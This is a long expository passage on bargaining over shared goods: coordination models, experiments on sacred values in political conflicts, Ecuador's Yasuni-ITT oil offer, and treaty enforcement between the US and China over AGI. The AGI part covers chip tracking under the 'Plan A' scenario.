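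Two rulers who value the shared good differently can still find a bargain whenever their valuations, measured against a private project, add up to more than 100 percent. If one values the shared good at 70 percent of a private project and the other at 40 percent, the first can contribute two units of resources for every one from the second. The first then gets 2.1 units of value for giving up 2, and the second gets 1.2 for giving up 1 (this reference's arithmetic).

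States that answer to their citizens are in a very different position. Suppose two states each have 100 million citizens, who all have equal holdings and value their private projects a million times as much as the shared good. If everyone switches to funding the shared good, each citizen gains 200-fold. Most of this gain doesn't depend on a treaty, because either state could tax its own citizens and give each of them a hundredfold gain, whatever the other state did. The second state's contribution doubles the total (this reference's arithmetic). Neither government has a reason to free-ride on the other, so this gain needs much less enforcement between states than most of what a settlement might include. The settlement only has to leave resources with states whose citizens have a say in how to spend them.

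A treaty matters more if citizens also share national goals. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to the nation a hundredth as much as a private project, and the universal good a ten-thousandth as much. If the nationalist and a billion compatriots all pay for the national good, each unit the nationalist contributes brings them ten million units of value. If all 10 billion people in the world pay for the universal good, it brings only one million. The nationalist therefore prefers to pay with the smaller group.

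If two nations are the same size, their citizens prefer a joint universal project only if they value it more than half as much as their own national one (this reference's arithmetic). This is the same threshold the two rulers faced. The temptation to cheat is also the same, since citizens who value the national good more than the universal one would like the other nation to pay for the universal good while they spend their own money at home.

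### Spreading power and keeping the power to tax

Forethought also worked out a larger example with $100 trillion of wealth. In it, people soon satisfy some basic wants, and they value private projects 5 billion times as much as the shared good. The table shows how they would spend the money.

| Who controls the wealth | Basic wants | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost $100 trillion | nothing |
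| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people, acting together | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

In the last two cases everyone has $10,000. People who act alone spend $400 on basic wants, because beyond that a private project gives them more per dollar. When they act together, each person's dollar brings $10 billion of spending on the shared good, which is worth twice as much to them as a dollar spent on a private project, so they cut their basic spending to $100. On Forethought's formula, each person's total value rises from 260 to 505 (this reference's arithmetic).

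The result is very sensitive to the number of people. If 4 billion people shared the same wealth and acted together, they would spend nothing on the shared good, while 6 billion would spend 98 percent on it (this reference's arithmetic). Nobody knows the real ratio of private to shared value, so nobody can say how widely power must spread before funding the shared good becomes worthwhile. Under the ratios Forethought considers plausible, it could take thousands of people or billions.

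Forethought concludes that power should be widely distributed, but that somebody must still be able to collect taxes. It warns against a libertarian future in which individuals fully control their own resources, and against a world of millions of independent states that nobody can force to contribute. The best arrangement in this model is one government, or a fairly small number, that taxes a broad population to fund what its voters choose.

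Spreading power without a way to coordinate can make things worse. It makes no difference in the table, where the shared good gets nothing either way. But with diminishing returns, a dictator runs short of private wants worth satisfying and spends the rest on other things, while the same wealth spread among many people has many sets of private wants to satisfy first. Suppose each of 100 people values private spending at its square root and shared spending at half its square root. A dictator with these tastes would put 20 percent of all resources into the shared good. The 100 people would put in a total of about a quarter of one percent if each acted alone, and 96 percent if they coordinated (this reference's arithmetic).

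For some value curves, dictatorship leaves more for the shared good than even perfect coordination does. If each person's private wants stop completely at a fixed amount, a dictator spends that amount only once before turning to the shared good, while a hundred people have to spend it a hundred times.

The million-owner model leaves out other reasons to spread or concentrate power. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views, and that people who rise to absolute power tend to be unusually bad. He also conceded that it isn't crazy to want very few actors in charge during a period when any one of many actors could cause a global catastrophe.

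Forethought describes a possible route to the shared good, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, that needs neither taxes nor many owners. A very large universe probably contains many decision-makers who reason much as people on Earth do but are too far away to contact. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, introduces the idea with two artificial agents that run identical code and play a prisoner's dilemma. Neither can influence the other, but each one's choice is strong evidence of what the other will choose. Similarly, a dictator who spends a galaxy on the shared good gets evidence that a huge number of similar decision-makers are doing the same. A dictator who holds out gets evidence that they are holding out too, so there is nobody to free-ride on. Whether this is a reason to contribute is disputed in decision theory. It is one under evidential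 decision theory, where an action's value depends partly on what it indicates about the rest of the world, but not under standard causal decision theory, where only the action's effects count. Even if the evidential theory is right, Treutlein leaves open which compromise the distant parties would choose and whether some of them would do better by forming a smaller group. MacAskill said in the same interview that the idea makes him more optimistic, but that he wouldn't put much weight on premises this controversial.

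### Fixed budgets and worthless goals

The case for coordination assumes that people buy more of the shared good when it becomes cheaper for them. Many people today don't seem to do this. They rarely give a much larger share of their income when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought. If everyone sets aside 2 percent for shared goods whatever the price, those goods get 2 percent whether there is a dictator, a million separate owners, or a perfectly enforced agreement.

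Forethought shows how such a habit could arise from a bargain inside one person. Suppose one part of the person cares only about private goods, the other cares only about shared ones, and both value their goods logarithmically. The Nash bargain between them divides the person's money in fixed proportions, however rich the person becomes. If the second part valued shared goods linearly instead, the proportion spent on them would grow with wealth. So we can't infer from today's fixed budgets how people would spend a galaxy, but those budgets are a reason not to assume that a huge discount would change anyone's behaviour.

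The model also requires people to share a goal while still wanting different things for themselves. If their values converge completely, they will all fund the same goals without a deal, and if their values have nothing in common, there is no shared good to fund. When only some people share a goal, they can still make a smaller deal among themselves, as long as there are enough of them to pass the threshold.

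What people agree on may matter more than how strongly they care about it. In a society far above the threshold, even a weak shared preference can attract nearly all spending, whether or not it is good. Forethought's examples are punishing wrongdoers excessively, which it considers worse than nothing, and leaving vast regions of space as nature reserves, which it considers worth nothing. It would rather people spent the resources on themselves. It doesn't expect such cases to dominate, since most people's values aren't directly opposed, but it doesn't estimate how common they would be.

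MacAskill suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that knowledge, survival and a growing population could become the goals most widely shared among different societies. Almost any civilisation needs them to achieve anything else, and people often come to value useful things for their own sake. If only happiness is valuable in itself, these societies might cooperate perfectly and still spend their galaxies on things with no value in themselves.

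An agreement among humans alone could go wrong in a similar way. People may especially value minds like their own and pay for societies of happy humans, even if other kinds of minds could get more joy or freedom from the same resources. Each owner would then have made an excellent trade by their own standards, but the minds that could have benefited most would never exist.

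## When people refuse to trade: experiments on sacred values in political conflicts

People refuse some exchanges whatever the other side offers. A government might reject a generous share of space because the agreement also required it to give up a holy city. The models that divide galaxies between rival groups, or pool the risks of a race between two powers, don't account for such refusals because they assume that each party will accept any deal it values more than no deal.

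Psychologists use the term "sacred value" for a commitment that people won't trade away, whether or not it is religious. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define it as a value that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with ordinary goods is wrong. Offering money for it is a taboo trade-off. In two of their experiments, people responded to such trade-offs with moral outrage and with "moral cleansing", an effort to reaffirm their own decency. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, argue that sacred values can make choices easier, because someone who treats a value as inviolable has nothing to weigh up.

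### Three versions of a peace deal

Most early research on sacred values asked American students about imaginary situations. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) instead surveyed people with a stake in a real dispute: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

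All the participants opposed the compromises in the study, but only some opposed them absolutely. Among the settlers, 46 percent said the Jewish people must never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. Palestinian refugees claim a right of return to their former homes in Israel, and more than 80 percent of the refugees in the study held this right sacred. Among the students, 54 percent treated both the right of return and Jerusalem as sacred.

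The researchers ran two experiments in each group. They showed each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical deal, chosen at random: a basic compromise, the same compromise plus a material gain, or the same compromise plus a symbolic concession by the other side. Every deal included a Jewish state and a Palestinian state. The table gives one experiment from each group.

| Group | Basic compromise | Added material gain | Added symbolic concession |
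|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

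Ginges and colleagues designed the symbolic concessions to have no material effect. For example, the settlers' basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel, so the Palestinians' renunciation would have made no practical difference.

The researchers then measured anger and disgust at the deal and support for violent opposition to it. They also asked refugees how much joy they would feel on hearing of a suicide attack. As bargaining theory predicts, a material gain reduced opposition among participants who had not ruled out compromise. Among the absolutists, the same gain increased anger and support for violence. A non-monetary gain also hardened the absolutists' opposition in one of the settler experiments, where the deal added a life of peace and prosperity, free of the threat of war or terrorism.

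Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust (a factor of 0.518) and the odds that a refugee would feel joy at a suicide attack (0.519). They cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three quarters (0.25). If 20 percent of a group would have reacted that strongly to the basic deal, halving the odds would reduce that share to about 11 percent, and cutting them by three quarters would reduce it to about 6 percent (this reference's arithmetic). The concessions didn't make participants more confident that the deal would be carried out, so greater trust probably doesn't explain the change.

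These results are striking, but the groups were fairly small, with only about 90 absolutist settlers who would have seen each version of a deal (this reference's arithmetic). People who are less angry about an agreement, or who no longer support violence against it, also may still not consent to it and could vote against it.

A symbolic concession that involves no land or money may still require the side making it to break a taboo of its own. In one refugee experiment, Israel's symbolic concession was to recognise the historic legitimacy of the right of return. In one settler experiment, the same recognition was the basic compromise that Ginges and colleagues expected to outrage settlers, even though Israel would take in no refugees.

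### Iran's nuclear programme

Jerusalem and the West Bank have been holy to many people for centuries. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians online, a little over half of them living in Iran, to find out whether a newer issue could become sacred. They asked 1,418 about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. Fourteen percent of the first group and 13 percent of the second said Iran shouldn't stop the programme they were asked about, however great the benefits of stopping.

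In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear programmes and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. A second version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third added the threat of more sanctions if Iran refused. Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, the payment and the threat had similar effects, so the researchers analysed the two groups together. Either addition lowered approval of the deal by roughly 0.3 of a standard deviation and raised the anger that participants expected from the Iranian public by roughly 0.4. These are modest changes, calculated for this reference on the assumption that a third of the group saw each version. Neither addition affected the responses of the other participants.

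For nuclear weapons, money and sanctions did not backfire even among people who held the programme sacred. This is weak evidence for or against the backfire effect found for nuclear energy, because only 75 people held nuclear weapons sacred. If the true effect on anger were as large as it was for nuclear energy, there would have been little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting it in a group that size (this reference's arithmetic). When the researchers compared the two programmes directly, the difference in the backfire effect fell just short of statistical significance for anger and was far from significant for approval.

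The sample was also unrepresentative, since 83 percent of participants were men and about three quarters had a degree. People who held the programme sacred were more religious on average and more likely to endorse the Islamic Republic's flag. Although 14 percent of the public is too few to block a deal in a referendum, a minority of that size could block one if it included the country's leaders.

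### Other evidence on money and gestures

An earlier study, *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009), also found that offers of money increased disapproval among Iranians who held the nuclear programme sacred. It had only 72 participants, according to Begley's *When Nukes Become Sacred*. Ginges, Atran and Douglas Medin worked on both Iranian studies and the 2007 experiments, so the evidence that offering money backfires comes largely from one group of researchers. No independent team seems to have run an exact replication.

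The evidence for symbolic concessions is broader. *Looking backward to move forward*, by Hameiri and Nadler, reports three field experiments on acknowledging the other side's suffering. Israeli Jews became more willing to make concessions when they were led to think that Palestinians acknowledged Jewish victimhood, and the same was true of Palestinians when they thought that Israeli Jews acknowledged theirs.

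Other work shows that material interests can soften political positions. In *Valuing Peace*, a randomised field experiment in Israel, exposure to the stock market raised the likelihood of voting for the left in the 2015 election by 5 to 6 percentage points, from a base of 25 percent. It also made participants more willing to make concessions to settle the conflict with the Palestinians. Participants had gained a financial interest in the country's future, but nobody was paying them to give up a sacred claim, which may be why the effect ran the other way.

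*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025) looked for deals that both Palestinians and Israelis would prefer to the status quo. In 2022, the researchers asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank possible agreements. Each agreement covered eight issues, such as settlements, prisoners and water, and either changed or kept the present arrangement on each, which makes 256 combinations. The researchers used the rankings to estimate how much each side valued each change, then added up the values for every combination. Both sides preferred 55 of the 256 to the status quo.

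All 55 included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, the change that Israelis valued most. This fits the finding that symbolic concessions matter, since recognition changes no borders and transfers no money. But the best deals for both sides combined recognition with practical benefits, including free movement and the release of prisoners. Cavatorta and colleagues also cite research in Cyprus that found monetary compensation increased both Greek and Turkish Cypriots' support for an agreement.

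The survey can't show how common sacred values are, because its method assumes that people will accept a loss on one issue for a gain on another. A favourable average could hide absolutists who would refuse any such trade. A quarter of the Israelis preferred the status quo to every deal they saw, but they weren't asked why. Israelis who had suffered violence in the conflict, or knew someone who had, shared fewer than a third as many acceptable deals with the Palestinians as other Israelis did. The survey took place before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, which exposed far more people on both sides to violence.

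### How absolutes bend

Many people who declare a value absolute later compromise on it. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. A routine trade-off exchanges one ordinary good for another, and a tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another. A hospital that lets a patient die to save money makes a taboo trade-off. If it must choose which of two dying patients gets its only dose of a drug, the trade-off is tragic, and few people would call the doctors corrupt. An official who wants to save money therefore has a reason to talk about the other patients the money could treat.

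Leaders also make such choices. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) argues that a taboo against a weapon can stop constraining a decision-maker when it conflicts with another norm. One of his examples is General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff in the Second World War, who proposed using chemical weapons.

Sceptics conclude that such values are only "pseudo-sacred", and that people will give them up for a high enough price. Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, replies that people in real conflicts sacrifice their lives, and sometimes their families, for values they hold sacred. *The price of your soul* adds some evidence from an experiment with real money, in which participants could earn up to $100 by signing statements that contradicted their own choices. Most refused to sign for at least some of their choices, even though signing committed them to nothing. However,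 refusing these sums is only weak evidence that they would refuse a fortune.

Peer pressure may change minds where money doesn't, though the findings conflict. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran found in *Sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* that Palestinians with sacred values were less open to social influence. But in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, about 30 supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda said they were less willing to fight and die after learning that their peers were less willing. The shift was about as large for sacred values as for other values.

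Interviews suggest that leaders who refuse to sell an absolute claim can still compromise on it. When Atran offered Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, a deal without a right of return, he refused. When Atran added American aid, Abu Marzouk became angry and replied, "We do not sell ourselves for any amount." He then said an Israeli apology for 1948 would be important as a beginning, but not enough. Other Hamas leaders suggested that they could keep the right of return in principle and accept a token return in practice, along with an apology and financial compensation to victims. So they might accept money as compensation for a wrong, but not in exchange for giving up the right. Benjamin Netanyahu said he could consider a deal if Palestinians sincerely accepted Israel's right to exist and changed their textbooks.

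Atran concedes that such statements may be posturing, and that his theory of sacred values doesn't try to model leaders' strategic decisions. No one had to sign anything, and the more militant Palestinian leaders objected. Iran's later conduct is a better test of what a government will do. In 2015 it accepted limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, even though the 2010 survey had found that material incentives backfired. But the survey had asked about giving up a nuclear energy programme, and Iran kept one under the deal. A negotiator who took the declared refusal to compromise literally would have missed the deal, though ignoring it might have led them to ask for too much.

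### Wording an AGI settlement

The form of an offer could matter more to an AGI settlement than its size. In the example where the United States and China each have an even chance of winning 10,000 units of resources, each values an even split at 92 percent of total victory and racing at 50 percent. If there is only a 30 percent chance that China will accept the split as legitimate, proposing it raises China's expected value from 50 to 63 percent. Offering China another 1,000 units would add less than one percentage point, even if the larger offer gave no offence. A different form of agreement that raised the chance of acceptance to 80 percent would add 21 points. (The arithmetic is this reference's, and the chances of acceptance are invented.)

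Even a fair division can fail if it looks like a surrender. In *Concessions for Concession's Sake*, Assouline and Trager (2021) presented settlements with the same outcome but different descriptions to representative samples of Jewish Israelis and Palestinians. Approval depended strongly on whether the settlement was described as a negotiating defeat for one side, but only among people the researchers had first primed to feel indignant. An earlier Israeli study, *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* (2006), found that Jewish Israelis rated a compromise more highly when a news report said the Palestinians had rejected it. A government that boasts at home about its share of the galaxies could therefore make the same treaty harder to ratify abroad.

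The experiments give some support to Tomasik's suggestion that people compromise more readily when the other side also gives up something sacred. But in an AGI settlement each side would have to recognise the other's sacrifice as real, and a democracy and an autocracy may disagree about what counts as a sacrifice.

Some of the sacred values that would matter in an AGI settlement may not exist yet. Nuclear energy became sacred to some Iranians within a few decades, and Dehghani and colleagues point to the Iranian government's insistence that the programme was an inalienable right. Governments that describe a national AI programme in similar terms could make it harder for their successors to share control of it. Nobody has shown that this is happening with AI, and the Iranian survey doesn't prove that official rhetoric made nuclear energy sacred.

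Existing sacred values could also disrupt a bargain between the United States and China. Atran reports a 2025 survey of 613 people in Taiwan who would be likely to respond to an invasion, including reservists and emergency workers. The researchers classed 49 percent as holding democracy sacred and identifying completely with Taiwan. If the two powers treated Taiwan as something to trade, they could reach terms that people there would fight.

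No experiment has tested what people would refuse to trade in the far future. According to Atran, sacred values don't weaken with distance in time or space, so someone who considers it a duty to prevent suffering might care as much about suffering in another galaxy as on Earth. But people may be more willing to trade ownership of that galaxy, since nobody has lived there, buried their dead there or fought a war over it. Two powers might therefore find it easier to divide distant galaxies than to agree about a city on Earth.

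## Ecuador's offer to leave the Yasuní oil in the ground

In 2007, President Rafael Correa told the UN General Assembly that Ecuador would leave 846 million barrels of oil, about a fifth of its reserves, under Yasuní National Park indefinitely. In return, he asked other countries for at least $3.6 billion, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador*. Ecuador's government was willing to set a price, unlike the Hamas leader whom Atran interviewed, who refused to sell a claim he held sacred.

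The park covers 982,000 hectares of the Amazon and may have more species than anywhere else in South America. The oil lies in three fields, Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT), which make up Block 43. South of these fields live the Tagaeri and Taromenane, Waorani groups who chose isolation after outsiders first contacted their people in the 1950s. According to Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador* (2026), drilling nearby could expose them to forced contact, disease and food shortages. They had a great deal to gain from the trade, but nobody could ask them about its terms.

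### The price and the guarantee

An Ecuadorian government fact sheet, available from the International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO), put the forgone income at $7.2 billion. The government asked outsiders for half and counted the other half as Ecuador's own contribution. It also estimated that leaving the oil in the ground would avoid 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. By this reference's arithmetic, Ecuador was asking outsiders for about $4.30 a barrel, or $8.80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. EU emission permits cost roughly twice as much per tonne in 2010, but less than $8.80 by 2013.

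Setting up a fund took three years. Correa stopped his negotiators from signing at the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009, as Global Policy Forum recounts, and the next month he publicly rejected any outside control over how Ecuador spent the money. In August 2010, Ecuador and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) agreed on a trust fund. Mongabay's *An Analysis of the Historic Yasuní Fund Agreement* (2010) notes that Ecuador's government held three of the six votes on the fund's steering committee, and that the chair, also from the government, could break ties. The fund would first invest in renewable energy, and only the income from those projects would pay for conservation and social programmes.

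Donors who gave at least a minimum amount would receive a guarantee certificate. If Ecuador decided to drill, it would owe them the face value of their contribution. Under UNDP's *Standard Administrative Arrangement (SAA) for the Ecuador Yasuni ITT Trust Fund*, the certificates paid no interest and Ecuador itself would have to make the refund. The guarantee was weak because Ecuador's government had stopped paying some of its foreign bonds in December 2008, calling them illegitimate.

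Even a government that honoured the certificates might have found it profitable to drill. With inflation of 2.5 percent a year, a refund after 20 years would have had 61 percent of the original buying power. If the expected income from the oil had doubled to $14.4 billion, Ecuador could have returned the full $3.6 billion and kept $10.8 billion (this reference's arithmetic). The donors would in effect have made an interest-free loan to Ecuador, which could cancel the deal whenever oil became valuable enough.

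### What arrived by 2013

Ecuador had promised to refund donors if the fund didn't reach $100 million by the end of 2011. At the deadline, the government announced $116 million, counting promises as well as cash, and kept the offer open. Later counts put the pledges as high as $336 million. But by August 2013, only about $11 million had reached the UN fund and $2 million had reached a separate national fund. Together, that was less than 0.4 percent of the target, and the government had spent $7.3 million on the fundraising campaign.

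Correa withdrew the offer that month, saying the world had failed Ecuador. The National Assembly then declared drilling in the park in the national interest, which overrode the ban on extraction in national parks. Block 43 began producing in 2016.

### The referendum and the wells

Campaigners spent years trying to reverse the decision and won a referendum, held on 20 August 2023. Nearly 59 percent of those who chose yes or no voted to keep the block's oil in the ground indefinitely, although nobody was offering to pay Ecuador this time.

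The Constitutional Court had said that a yes vote would require the state to suspend all production within a year. Before the vote, the state oil company, Petroecuador, had told the court that it could switch off the wells progressively in four months. A year after the vote, the government presented a schedule that ran until December 2029, with 10 wells to close in 2024 and 48 a year after that, as reported in Primicias' *Exclusiva* (2024). Bermeo Guarderas (2025), who represented the referendum's organisers before the court, objected that this schedule confuses plugging a well, which takes about two weeks, with closing its valves, which takes minutes.

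Two accidents partly support his objection. In June 2024, a pipeline stoppage cut the block's output from 51,465 barrels a day to 7,590 within a week, and production was back to normal by 9 July. In September 2026, a blown fuse automatically shut down 161 wells, according to Infobae's *Una falla en un fusible paralizó 161 pozos* (2026). These stoppages make it hard to justify, on technical grounds alone, a five-year wait for the oil to stop flowing, although an emergency stop isn't a safe permanent closure.

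Production has fallen since the vote but is far from zero. The first two figures in the table come from Bermeo Guarderas's filing, the third from Richani (2026), *Petroecuador Oil & Gas Production Reaches 370,000 BOED in June*, and the last, for the day before the fuse failed, from Infobae.

| Period | Barrels a day from Block 43 |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | 57,280 |
| 2024, average | 48,240 |
| January to April 2026, average | 43,000 |
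| 5 September 2026 | 39,852 |

The total fall is about 30 percent in three years (this reference's arithmetic), and some of it may be ordinary depletion. President Daniel Noboa promised to respect the vote when he took office, but later suggested a delay to preserve revenue. In March 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also ordered Ecuador to stop production in the block to protect the isolated groups. La República's *Indígenas Waorani de Ecuador exigen cumplir con cierre de bloque petrolero* (2026) reported that Waorani communities were still demanding a faster closure in August 2026. By 11 September, Petroecuador had restored the output it lost because of the fuse, according to ABC Color's *Bloque petrolero en reserva amazónica de Ecuador recupera producción tras fallas* (2026).

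### Why donors didn't pay

The clearest statement of a donor's reasons came from Germany. Its parliament had backed the idea in 2008, and supporters hoped it would become the largest contributor. But the development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to pay into the fund, objecting to paying a country for not doing something and warning that other oil producers would ask for the same. Germany offered conventional aid for the wider Yasuní region instead. Some supporters saw imitation as an advantage. Mongabay's analysis argued that the plan would matter for the climate only if countries such as Peru, Bolivia and Nigeria copied it. A finance ministry could read that as a list of future bills. (Whether such a request is an ordinary offer or a kind of threat is a separate problem.)

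Donors could also free-ride on one another, and the fund did little to prevent it. Its $100 million threshold was under 3 percent of the full price, so an early donor had no assurance that anyone would supply the other $3.5 billion. Free-riding is a plausible cause of the small sum collected, but the payment figures alone can't confirm it. Governments may have given little because they didn't value the forest very much, and the financial crisis had also strained their budgets.

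There is better evidence that donors were right to doubt later governments, but it doesn't show that this doubt stopped them from paying. Ecuador already banned extraction in national parks, but the Assembly overrode that ban within months of the plan's collapse. Since then, Ecuador's governments have missed a deadline that followed from a referendum and defied an order from an international court. A promise to foreign donors would probably not have been much harder to break. Donors who had paid might have lobbied Ecuador to keep its promise, but their certificates gave them only a claim to a refund.

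The remaining doubt is whether Ecuador would have extracted the oil if nobody had paid, which Ord called a matter of counterfactual trust. Ecuador did drill when the money failed to arrive, and it has kept pumping even after its voters told it to stop, so the skeptics were wrong on this point. Donors had some reason to wonder, because the government's fact sheet said that 78 percent of citizens supported the plan, and a country that asks for only half of its lost income presumably puts some value on the forest itself.

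They had a stronger case about oil as a whole. While the government was offering to protect ITT, it was also discussing drilling in the neighbouring Block 31 and planning to lease at least ten new concessions in the southeastern Amazon. Amazon Watch's *Ecuador Signs Historic Yasuni-ITT Deal with UNDP* (2010) reported Indigenous groups' concerns about these plans. Producers elsewhere could also replace ITT's oil, which would supply the world for only about ten days (this reference's arithmetic). A donor who cared about the Tagaeri would still have got what they paid for, because replacing the oil from elsewhere would not undo that protection. But a donor who cared mainly about the climate might have got much less than 407 million tonnes of avoided emissions.

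Of the four explanations, fear of setting a precedent has the most direct support as a motive, though mainly from one government. Free-riding and distrust of future governments fit both the fund's design and the result. Doubt that Ecuador would really drill is the weakest explanation, unless it includes doubt that total oil production would fall if Ecuador left the oil in the ground.

### The Galápagos debt swap

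Ecuador did complete a large conservation deal in May 2023, three months before the referendum. It bought back about $1.6 billion of its bonds at roughly 40 cents on the dollar, using a new $656 million loan. The Inter-American Development Bank guaranteed part of the loan, and a US government agency insured it against political risk. Ecuador expected to save more than $1.1 billion in debt payments and committed about $323 million over 18.5 years to marine conservation around the Galápagos Islands.

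This deal depended far less on generosity. Bondholders sold because they liked the price, and the new lenders expected to earn interest. Enforcement was also stronger, because the conservation commitments were part of the same package of contracts as the loan. If Ecuador stops paying the conservation fund, it risks a default, and missed targets can bring financial penalties.

Latin American debt campaigners objected that the parties kept important terms confidential, that islanders had too little say, and that the organisers registered the fund in Delaware rather than Ecuador. It is also unclear how much protection the swap added, because Ecuador had created the Hermandad marine reserve near the islands in January 2022, more than a year before the deal closed. However, Ecuador had announced the reserve alongside plans for a debt swap.

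The swap also required a much smaller sacrifice. Its conservation spending averages about $17 million a year, compared with the $277 million a year over 13 years that Ecuador wanted for leaving the Yasuní oil in the ground (this reference's arithmetic). Ecuador had to regulate fishing and fund patrols, but it didn't have to give up one of its most productive oil fields.

### Paying for each year of protection

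The Yasuní plan would have spread donors' payments over 13 years in return for a permanent promise to leave the oil in the ground. After the last payment, Ecuador would have had all the money and all the oil, and only its duty to refund the certificates would have held it back from drilling.

Donors could instead have kept the $3.6 billion in an investment fund and paid Ecuador the returns while the oil stayed underground. At a real return of 5 percent, Ecuador would receive $180 million a year indefinitely. If it started to drill, the donors would stop paying and still have their capital. Ecuador would be protected too, because it would still have the oil if the donors stopped paying. But at the block's 2026 rate of production, $180 million a year equals a profit of only about $12 a barrel (this reference's arithmetic), so the payments might have to rise with the oil price.

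A newer forest scheme works in a similar way. Brazil launched the Tropical Forest Forever Facility in November 2025 with $5.5 billion in confirmed funds. The facility plans to invest its capital and pay countries about $4 a year for each hectare of standing forest, with deductions for forest loss detected by satellite. Norway made its $3 billion pledge conditional on the facility reaching $10 billion by the end of 2026, which gives Norway some of the assurance that early Yasuní donors lacked. However, the rate is far too low to compete with oil. For all of Yasuní National Park, it would come to about $3.9 million a year (this reference's arithmetic).

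Annual payments require a reliable way to check that the seller is keeping its promise. For oil this is fairly easy, since Petroecuador publishes its daily output and the wells are visible by satellite. The effects on the forest and its people are harder to check. Human Rights Watch found that the authorities had published no environmental monitoring reports on the block for the period after April 2024. Publishing the production figures hasn't stopped the drilling, because Ecuador loses no payment if it keeps pumping.

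### How far the case applies to AI powers

Some of the problems with the Yasuní offer would matter less between two AI powers. With only two parties, neither could wait for a third to contribute. They would also have more to lose without a deal. Most of the governments that ignored Correa's offer lost very little by their own standards, while a power that refused to share control of AGI might lose nearly everything in the race. Each power would also be giving up something the other wants, which may be easier to defend at home than sending billions of dollars abroad for a forest.

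Other differences make the AI case harder. Ecuador is a small country that needs foreign lenders, which gave the Galápagos contracts much of their force. Neither the United States nor China depends on outside creditors in that way. Inspectors can count barrels of oil, but progress in AI may be much harder to measure, especially if a government wants to hide it.

Payment in stages also works only while each side can still withhold something the other wants. Ecuador took about three years to go from deciding to drill to producing its first oil, so donors making annual payments would have had time to respond. If an AI power gained a decisive lead within months, its rival might have nothing left to withhold when the next payment was due.

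## Plan A and the enforcement of a treaty between AI powers

A government that expects to become much stronger has trouble making promises its rival can believe. The political scientist James Fearon described this commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). The rising power may sincerely offer to keep today's bargain, but both sides know it will be able to demand a better one once it is stronger. The declining power may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

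In a simple example, two powers are dividing 100 units of resources. A fight would destroy 20 units and leave the winner with the other 80. At even odds, each expects 40 units from fighting, so both would rather split the 100 equally. But both know that in a few years one of them will have a 90 percent chance of winning. It could then expect 72 units from a fight and would accept nothing less in negotiations, which leaves at most 28 for its rival. The rival can expect 40 units by fighting now and no more than 28 by waiting, so it fights, even though an equal split that lasted would have been better for both (this reference's arithmetic).

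Fearon also traced wars to private information, as when a government hides its weaknesses or bluffs about its resolve. Better intelligence can help with that, but it can't solve the commitment problem, which remains even if each side knows everything about the other.

In Moorhouse's model of a race between the United States and China, an even split of the 10,000 units is worth 3.70 to each power and total victory is worth 4. A power would keep to the split if breaking it offered an 80 percent chance of victory, worth 3.2, but would break it for a 99 percent chance, worth 3.96 (this reference's arithmetic). A treaty has to keep both powers from getting odds that good, or make sure they couldn't profit from them.

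### Counting chips and opening laboratories

The most detailed plan for such a treaty is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered its release on 9 July 2026. The group had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence leads to human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *Plan A* is a year-by-year story about what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

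The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. China signs the treaty because it shares many of America's fears about AI, and because it is losing the race and would do better with an enforced tie.

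Plan A does not require the two governments to trust each other. They first take joint control of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each one to a licensed buyer. The governments then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and sales records lead to many of the others. Plan A estimates that this search would find 98.5 percent of all chips. Both governments move the chips they find to declared data centres, where the other side's auditors install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it. Engineers would need another year or two to get the equipment ready.

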